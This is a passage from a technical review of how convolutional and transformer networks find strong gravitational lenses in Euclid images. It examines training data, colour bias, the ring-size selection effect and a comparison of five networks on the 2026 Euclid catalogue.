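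They report only one network for each training set, so random differences in training could account for part of the contrast. In the colour test, they also used different non-lenses for the two networks, ellipticals for A and other galaxies for B, so the colour comparison depends on the test images as well as the training.

More recent work on Euclid supports the emphasis on non-lenses. In *AstroVink*, Vincken, Rojas and colleagues (2026) retrained a lens finder with real lens candidates and with objects that earlier networks had flagged but people had rejected. The original version ranked 88 of 110 test lenses among its top 500 images, and the retrained version ranked all 110 there. Comparing different training subsets showed that the realistic non-lenses were key to this improvement.

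Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing deep-learning models*, changed one part of a network's training at a time and compared the results on a fixed test set. Their non-lenses included 8,800 objects that a network had flagged but volunteers rejected, and 4,200 that volunteers also mistook for lenses and only experts rejected. The choice of non-lenses substantially affected performance, as did a first stage of training on simulated lenses. Leaving out that stage reduced their measure of precision at high recall by 83.7% for networks that used only the visible band.

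These experiments show which training images a network needs, but not which features the finished network uses. Adding a new kind of non-lens to the training images might improve the results by teaching the network to check the colour of an arc, its curvature or the type of galaxy beside it.

### Making the changes more realistic

Telescope images never contain black squares or missing rings, so a network may be reacting partly to the hole. This may have happened with the double rings, where covering parts of the image away from the rings also lowered the scores. Filling the hole with realistic sky noise would help, and covering empty sky would show how much the patch itself matters. For simulated lenses, an even better option is to render the same galaxy again without the lensed source. This removes all the arcs, including light that the telescope has blurred into the centre, and leaves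 no hole.

*Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys* (2025) describes another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs, which is to degrade the data and then train a new network on them. The paper concerns weak lensing, the slight distortion of many galaxies' shapes. Because the new network was trained on degraded images, a drop in performance shows how much useful information the data have lost. But each change requires new training, and the result doesn't explain a network that has already searched a survey.

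The sensitivity probe can also test only the properties that someone has thought of, and Jacobs and colleagues didn't examine combinations of properties. Many properties of lenses are linked. Massive galaxies, for example, tend to be brighter and to have larger Einstein rings, so a drop in the score for bright galaxies could be due to their brightness or to the size of their rings. Sorting lenses by both properties would help, but it would require many more images. With 20 groups for each property, there would be 400 combinations, and 200 lenses in each would require 80,000 images.

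Occlusion and counterfactual tests on lens finders from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. (A counterfactual is a version of an image with just enough changed to alter its classification.) *LUMA* (2026), which describes a new CNN for finding lenses, bases its interpretation on the physical parameters of the lenses. Vincken and colleagues, who compared the five networks in the 2026 Euclid search, suspect that edge detection and contrast enhancement made one network favour bright galaxies, but they say this needs further testing. They suggest using Grad-CAM to find out whether a network focuses on the galaxy or on the lensed light. Dimming the galaxy while keeping the arc unchanged would be a more direct test.

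Counterfactual images already exist for ordinary galaxies. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) describes a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers, changes those numbers until the classification changes, and converts them back into an image. The new image has to stay close to the original, because if irrelevant details such as the background also change, the comparison explains little.

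Simulated lenses don't require such a network, because a simulator can change the source or the galaxy in front of it and recompute the whole image according to the laws of physics.

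## Do the inferred features predict which lenses are found and missed?

If OU-66 and OU-200 work the way their Deep Dream images suggest, astronomers should be able to predict which lenses the networks miss. Both networks seemed to respond to blue rings around red centres, so they should miss many lenses with red sources. OU-200 should miss more of these than OU-66, because Deep Dream turned a ring red in OU-200 but broke it up in OU-66. Both networks should find most compound lenses, since each contains at least one ordinary arc or ring. Wilde and colleagues ran the networks on simulated compound lenses whose arcs tend to be redder than those in the training set, so these simulations are relevant to all three predictions.

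### How a lens can go missing

The network isn't always the reason that a catalogue lacks a lens. Sonnenfeld, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strong lensing selection effects*, split the probability that a survey selects a lens into two factors:

P(selected) = P(detectable) × P(found).

A lens is detectable if the galaxy in front produces several images of the source and the telescope shows them as separate features. The share of lenses that a search finds depends on how many are detectable and how many of those the network recognises. If the telescope can separate the images in half of all lenses of a certain size, and the network recognises 40% of those, the catalogue will contain 20% of the lenses of that size. A perfect network would raise this only to 50%. Deep Dream and saliency maps can help explain only how well the network recognises detectable lenses.

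Both factors favour massive galaxies, whose lensed images lie further apart. In a simulated Euclid-like survey that detected rings down to 0.5 arcseconds, Sonnenfeld and colleagues found a 5% bias in the central dark matter mass of lens galaxies, compared with galaxies of the same stellar mass and size. They consider such biases small enough to ignore at the current precision. But they assume that the chance of finding a detectable lens depends only on its Einstein radius, so their estimate leaves out the bias that a network would add by also rejecting red sources.

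### Redder arcs, higher recall

Besides OU-66 and OU-200, Wilde and colleagues trained five variants that receive only some of the bands. The preprint gives the following recalls at a threshold of 0.5:

| Network | Bands | Single lenses (test set) | Compound arcs | Double rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OU-H | H | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| OU-J | J | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| OU-Y | Y | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
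| OU-JYH | Y, J, H | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OU-VIS | VIS | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| OU-66 | All four | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| OU-200 | All four | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

(The abstract gives recalls of up to 76% for compound arcs and 52% for double rings, which don't match those of any network in this table.) Each compound set contains 10,000 images, so chance can't explain the differences.

OU-66 and OU-200 both found a larger share of compound lenses than of single lenses, which seems to match the prediction about compound lenses. The prediction about red sources seems to fail, because the redder arcs had higher recall. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the colour difference could make the networks struggle with some configurations, but a simple colour bias would have lowered the recall of OU-200, which instead rose from 0.44 to 0.75.

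OU-H shows why neither conclusion is safe. It receives a single band, so it can't compare colours, yet its recall fell from 0.48 to 0.07. Redder arcs should if anything stand out better in H, the reddest band. Something other than colour must therefore differ between the two sets of images, and it changed one network's recall by a factor of nearly seven. There are several candidates:

- The compound lenses come from different software, with a round Gaussian blur instead of the three-fold pattern in the training images. An earlier version of these networks had already learned to exploit that pattern.
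- The compound images contain no unrelated background galaxies.
- The simulated galaxies have effective radii (the radius that contains half the light) drawn evenly from 0.2 to 7 arcseconds. Many of the sources may therefore be unusually large and produce conspicuous arcs.

Many of the compound arcs may not contain multiple images, because each lens galaxy could lie up to 5 arcseconds from the source along each axis. A simple lens produces multiple images of a point only if the point lies within one Einstein radius of the lens. With a radius of 1 arcsecond, about 3% of evenly drawn positions would qualify. Large sources would raise the share with some multiply imaged light. The researchers may also have discarded cases without multiple images or used much larger Einstein radii, but they don't mention a selection step.

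The most serious gap is the lack of non-lenses simulated with the same software. If OU-200 also flagged 70% of simulated images with no lensed source, a recall of 75% would be little evidence that it recognises lensing. Simulating each system again without its source would give the false-positive rate. Changing only the source's colour would properly test the colour bias.

Whether OU-66 or OU-200 shows the larger gain in recall on compound arcs depends on the baseline. Compared with the test set, recall was 2.9 times as high for OU-66 and 1.7 times as high for OU-200, which fits the idea that red arcs are harder for OU-200. Compared with the training set, where OU-66 found 38% of the lenses and OU-200 found 40%, the factors are 1.7 and 1.9, which contradicts that idea.

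Both networks found fewer of the double rings, although Deep Dream also closed the gaps in partial rings when the target was "lens", which might suggest that complete rings would score higher than arcs. The networks may have missed more double rings because the galaxies in that set line up to within 0.25 arcseconds, so more of the lensed light may be hidden in the glare of the lens galaxies.

### Four real systems with makeshift colours

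Both networks gave all four known compound lenses a score above 0.5. The archives did not have images in Euclid's bands, so Wilde and colleagues filled the four inputs with whatever the Hubble telescope or the Hyper Suprime-Cam on the Subaru telescope had recorded:

| System | VIS input | Y input | J input | H input | OU-66 | OU-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2S J02176-0513 | F606 | F606 | F814 | F814 | 0.999 | 0.985 |
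| HSC J142449-005322 | R | I | Z | Y | 0.930 | 0.710 |
| SDSS J1148+1930 | F475 | F606 | F606 | F814 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| SDSS J0946+1006 | F160 | F336 | F438 | F814 | 0.687 | 0.823 |

The number in a Hubble filter's name gives its approximate wavelength in nanometres, except for F160, an infrared filter at about 1,600 nanometres. Two of the systems contain duplicated bands. In SL2S J02176-0513 the J and H inputs are identical, so OU-200 can evidently give a high score without a difference between those two bands. The score could still depend on the difference between F606 and F814. Copying one band into all four inputs would remove colour and show how far the score drops.

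SDSS J0946+1006 has four different bands, but if the table is correct, the VIS input, which normally has the shortest wavelengths, received infrared light, and the Y input received ultraviolet. That may have contributed to its relatively low scores. It also means that a success here is weak evidence of how the networks would treat the same lens in Euclid's bands.

Four successes out of four are compatible with any true recall above about 47%. These systems were also conspicuous enough that astronomers had already discovered them. As with the simulations, there are no matching non-lenses, so a network that flagged every Hubble image would also have scored four out of four.

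### Do networks prefer large rings?

Properties other than colour could also bias a search. Herle, O'Riordan and Vegetti (2023), in *Selection functions of strong lens finding neural networks*, looked for them by comparing the lenses a network selects with all the lenses in its test set. They trained the same type of CNN on three sets of a million simulated single-band images, as sharp as Euclid's. One set has smooth lens galaxies, another has realistic ones with features such as spiral arms, and the third has lensed quasars instead of lensed galaxies.

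To measure how far the selection departs from the full population, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = ∫ p(x) ln[p(x) / q(x)] dx,

where *p* is the distribution of a property among all lenses and *q* its distribution among the selected ones. *D* is zero if the two are identical. If half of all lenses have large rings but 70% of the selected ones do, *D* is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.09. A small sample differs from the population by chance too, so Herle and colleagues also calculated *D* for random samples of the same size and counted only what exceeded that.

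Einstein radius had the strongest effect in all three networks. For the set with realistic galaxies, the medians changed as follows when they raised the threshold, expressed here in standard deviations (σ):

| Property | All lenses | Above 8σ | Above 12σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein radius (arcseconds) | 0.839 | 0.879 | 1.04 |
| Source radius (arcseconds) | 0.175 | 0.178 | 0.194 |
| Source Sérsic index | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.62 |

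The Sérsic index measures how concentrated a galaxy's light is towards its centre. Large, concentrated sources produce arcs that are easier to tell apart from the lens galaxy, and a large ring puts the arcs further from that galaxy. The network for quasars also favoured elongated lens galaxies. None of the three networks preferred a particular steepness of the lens galaxy's mass profile, so measurements of that steepness should be unaffected.

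(For the set with smooth galaxies, the paper gives medians of 1.25 for all lenses, 0.880 above 8σ and 1.04 above 12σ. This would be a preference for small rings, contrary to the text. The last two numbers are almost the same as those for the realistic galaxies, so they may be a copying error.)

These results seem to conflict with those from the Dark Energy Survey networks, whose scores barely depended on ring size. Part of the difference is that the Dark Energy Survey test began at 1.0 arcsecond, while half of the lenses in the table above have radii below 0.84 arcseconds. The test therefore left out the small rings that are hardest to separate from the galaxy inside them.

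The thresholds differ even more. Herle and colleagues convert a score *p* into a significance with

C = √2 erf⁻¹(p),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function from statistics. A score of 0.9, a typical threshold for a search, is only 1.6σ on this scale. A score of 8σ falls short of 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵, which takes a logit of 34, and 12σ takes a logit of 75. Suppose that small rings have logits around 10 and large rings around 40. Their scores are 0.99995 and practically 1, so a test that averages scores, like the one on the Dark Energy Survey networks, would find no difference. A threshold of 8σ would select only the large rings.

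At ordinary thresholds, the network trained on realistic galaxies found 99.6% of its test lenses, which leaves hardly any room for bias. The two studies are therefore compatible. The strict thresholds still matter because a survey can inspect only its highest-ranked images. But the exact values of σ depend heavily on the training simulations, so they shouldn't be applied to other networks.

Herle and colleagues examine one property at a time, although many properties are linked. In two of their three sets, for example, brighter lens galaxies also have larger rings. *LUMA* describes statistical models that relate a small CNN's performance to the parameters of the simulated lenses, including the size of the ring, its distortion by outside mass and the concentration of the light. These models can include all the parameters together. The simulations also pair galaxies with lensed images at random,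 so a bright galaxy is no more likely than a faint one to have a large ring. This makes the effects of brightness and size easier to separate, but it also makes the simulations somewhat less realistic.

The approach could predict which lenses a search will miss, but only within the range of its simulations. *LUMA*'s rings have radii from 1.4 to 5.0 arcseconds. The typical candidate in the 2026 Euclid catalogue is smaller, at 0.85 arcseconds, and Herle and colleagues cite a forecast in which the radii of Euclid's lenses peak at around 0.5. The simulated images are also greyscale, so the analysis can't show whether a classifier is more likely to detect lenses with blue arcs.

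### Red arcs that real searches missed

*Systematic comparison of neural networks used in discovering strong gravitational lenses* (More, Cañameras and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about red sources. It compares four networks that separate teams built to search three-band images from a ground-based survey with the Hyper Suprime-Cam. The teams kept one field out of their training data. That field contains 42 lenses and strong candidates that other methods, or networks working on a different survey, had found.

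Most of the four networks missed two lenses with significantly redder arcs. More and colleagues think the training sets contained too few lenses of this kind, the same explanation that Deep Dream suggested for the OU networks. This supports the prediction, but the sample is only two lenses, and the comparison doesn't include how many red arcs the networks found. The networks also tended to miss other unusual lenses. One had a very distant, compact lens galaxy, and another had images so far apart that one lay outside the picture. Two had a single thick arc with little or no visible counter-image.

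The comparison also shows how strongly the training set affects what a network finds. Two of the networks learned from simulations by Cañameras and colleagues or close equivalents, and the other two from simulations by Jaelani and colleagues. The table gives the area under the ROC curve:

| Test lenses | Cañameras | Shu | Jaelani | Ishida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated by Cañameras's method | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
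| Simulated by Jaelani's method | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Real lenses and candidates | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

When Ishida's team retrained its network on Cañameras's data without changing the design, its result for real lenses rose from 0.82 to 0.97. Cañameras's network performed substantially worse when trained on Jaelani's data. A preference that appears in a generated image may therefore come more from the training set than from the network's design. This is a further reason to doubt that the contrast between OU-66 and OU-200, which learned from the same simulations, comes from the number of pixels alone or would remain after retraining on other data.

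Good rankings on simulations also don't guarantee good rankings on real observations. Ishida's original network was nearly perfect on Jaelani's simulated lenses but the weakest of the four networks on real ones.

More and colleagues also traced the stages at which one search missed candidates. Searches by three of the four teams had together found 138 good candidates in the field beyond the 42 known ones, and Cañameras's search had not selected 58 of them. In this search, at least, the network caused most of the misses. It rejected 42 of the 58, while the initial cuts on the galaxy catalogue removed 8 and human inspectors gave the other 8 low grades.

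### Five networks on the same Euclid images

In November 2026, Vincken and colleagues compared the five networks behind the 2026 Euclid catalogue, each of which had ranked the same 68 million galaxies. For a closer comparison, the team had also kept 50 square degrees of sky, with about 1.4 million objects, out of all training. Volunteers and experts identified 627 sure or probable lenses there. (Some systems appear in two overlapping pictures, so the number of separate lenses is 500.)

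| Network | Bands | Lenses in its top 2,000 | Lenses lost without it | What it tends to rank highly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroVink | VIS | 399 | 46 | Large rings and complex systems |
| OU-100-R8 | VIS | 217 | 18 | Small arcs close to the galaxy |
| Four-layer CNN | VIS | 153 | 8 | Small arcs close to the galaxy |
| Zoobot | VIS | 272 | 30 | Faint systems |
| NN5, two networks based on Zoobot | VIS, J, H | 422 | 51 | Large rings and bright galaxies |

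AstroVink is a vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another from the start, and the others are CNNs. The table's counts of lenses found must be for each network's top 2,000, although the paper labels them as being for the top 10,000. The paper's text gives a range of 153 to 422 for the top 2,000, which matches the table, and 276 to 534 for the top 10,000.

To compare the rankings, Vincken and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of networks. It is 1 if two networks put the lenses in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.21 for AstroVink and OU-100-R8 to 0.61 for OU-100-R8 and the four-layer CNN. In their top 2,000, OU-100-R8 found 217 of the 627 lenses and the four-layer CNN found 153, with 110 in common. The researchers regard this overlap as small for such similar rankings, but it is about twice the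 53 lenses that two unrelated selections of those sizes would share.

Inspecting the top 2,000 objects from each of the five networks recovers 569 of the 627 lenses, compared with 422 from the best single network. Much of this gain comes from looking at more pictures, because the five lists can contain up to 10,000 objects in total. The best network finds 534 lenses in its own top 10,000, so combining networks adds 35 lenses for about the same effort. Even this may overstate the benefit of combining networks, because a single network's longer list could contain lenses that nobody looked at. The volunteers saw every object in a network's top 2,000, but only half of those ranked from 2,000 to 6,000 and a quarter of those from 6,000 to 12,000.

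Networks vary a great deal in which properties they favour. Herle and colleagues expected lens-finding CNNs in general to prefer large rings, as theirs did. AstroVink and NN5 rank large systems highly, but the other three CNNs rank lenses lower once the Einstein radius exceeds about 1.5 to 2 arcseconds. The two results cover somewhat different lenses. The simulated rings in the smooth-galaxy set reach only 2 arcseconds, while some of the real systems are groups or clusters of galaxies that extend beyond the 10-arcsecond images. Most of the Euclid networks also rank rounder lenses higher, whereas Herle and colleagues' networks slightly favoured elongated ones.

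All five networks give lower ranks to lens galaxies with a Sérsic index below about 2, which are mostly disk galaxies. Vincken and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, since many of the simulated lenses use luminous red galaxies, which are usually ellipticals. Adding another network with the same bias wouldn't help find disk lenses.

These trends come from the 7,963 lenses, about half of the catalogue, for which the team could fit a good mass model. The fits succeeded for 67% of the sure lenses but only 43% of the probable ones, so the clearest systems are over-represented.

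### A successor without colour

OU-100-R8 started from weights of the 2022 work and then trained on simulations and real Euclid images. Vincken and colleagues don't specify which earlier network supplied the weights, but OU-VIS would fit most easily because its first kernels already take a single band. OU-100-R8 averages the scores of eight CNNs, each trained on a differently rotated or flipped version of the data. Rotating both lenses and non-lenses would avoid the blur shortcut of the 2022 work.

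OU-100-R8 receives only the VIS band, so it can't compare the colours of a ring and its centre. It may still miss red sources, since their arcs can be faint in visible light. Any such misses would have to come from that faintness or the shape of the arc, not from the rule about blue rings and red centres that the Deep Dream images suggested. The 2022 findings about colour therefore don't apply to this network, even though it inherited some of its weights.

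The lenses that only OU-100-R8 ranked in its top 2,000 include several compact systems with small arcs, and its false positives include ring galaxies and spirals. One would expect this from a network that relies on shape and has no colour information. But Zoobot, which also uses only VIS, has similar false positives and tends to find quite different lenses.

NN5 is the only network that receives colour information. Some of the lenses that it alone ranked highly have redder arcs, which is the opposite of the 2022 worry that colour would lead a network to reject red sources. Its false positives are mostly smooth, bright ellipticals instead of spirals. In one lens, adding the near-infrared bands reveals a possible second lensed source that isn't immediately visible in VIS. However, NN5 also differs from the other networks in its image processing and file format, so the comparison doesn't show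 how much of the difference in results is due to colour. Running NN5 on the same lenses with the near-infrared bands replaced by copies of VIS would be more informative, though these images would be unlike those it was trained on.

### Lenses that every network ranks low

A lens enters the Euclid catalogue only if at least one network ranks it highly and people then accept it. The catalogue can therefore reveal lenses that one network misses and another finds, but not lenses that all of them miss. The same problem affects the 627 lenses in the separate field, most of which the volunteers saw because a network had selected them. The five top-10,000 lists together recover 623 of the 627, but the way the sample was made nearly guaranteed this.

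One might try to estimate the missing lenses from the overlap between networks, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked ones they catch again. If two networks find *n₁* and *n₂* lenses independently and share *m* of them, the total should be about

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

For AstroVink and NN5, which share 317 lenses, this gives an estimate of 399 × 422 / 317 = 531 lenses. For OU-100-R8 and the four-layer CNN, it gives 302. Both estimates are below the 627 lenses already known in the field. The method fails because the networks aren't independent. They tend to find the same easy lenses, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low.

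The volunteers also looked at about 30,000 objects, 2.2% of those in the field, chosen at random and so regardless of how the networks scored them. Vincken and colleagues don't report how many lenses this sample contributed. Even if the volunteers found none in it that the networks had missed, the field could still contain about 140 such lenses, because a sample of this size would have a 5% chance of including none of them. This assumes that people recognise every lens they see. A larger random sample would give a tighter limit, but lenses are so rare that it would take a great deal of work.

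Astronomers could also start from lenses discovered at other wavelengths. Wilde and colleagues point to dusty star-forming galaxies, which are red or invisible in ordinary images but bright in submillimetre light, between infrared and radio. They estimate one bright submillimetre lens per 7.5 square degrees, or about 250 in the 1,900 square degrees of Euclid's first main release if submillimetre surveys covered all of it. The ranks that networks give these lenses would test the prediction about red sources on a sample that no optical network had selected. Astronomers would first have to exclude lenses whose arcs don't appear in any Euclid band, since no network could find them.
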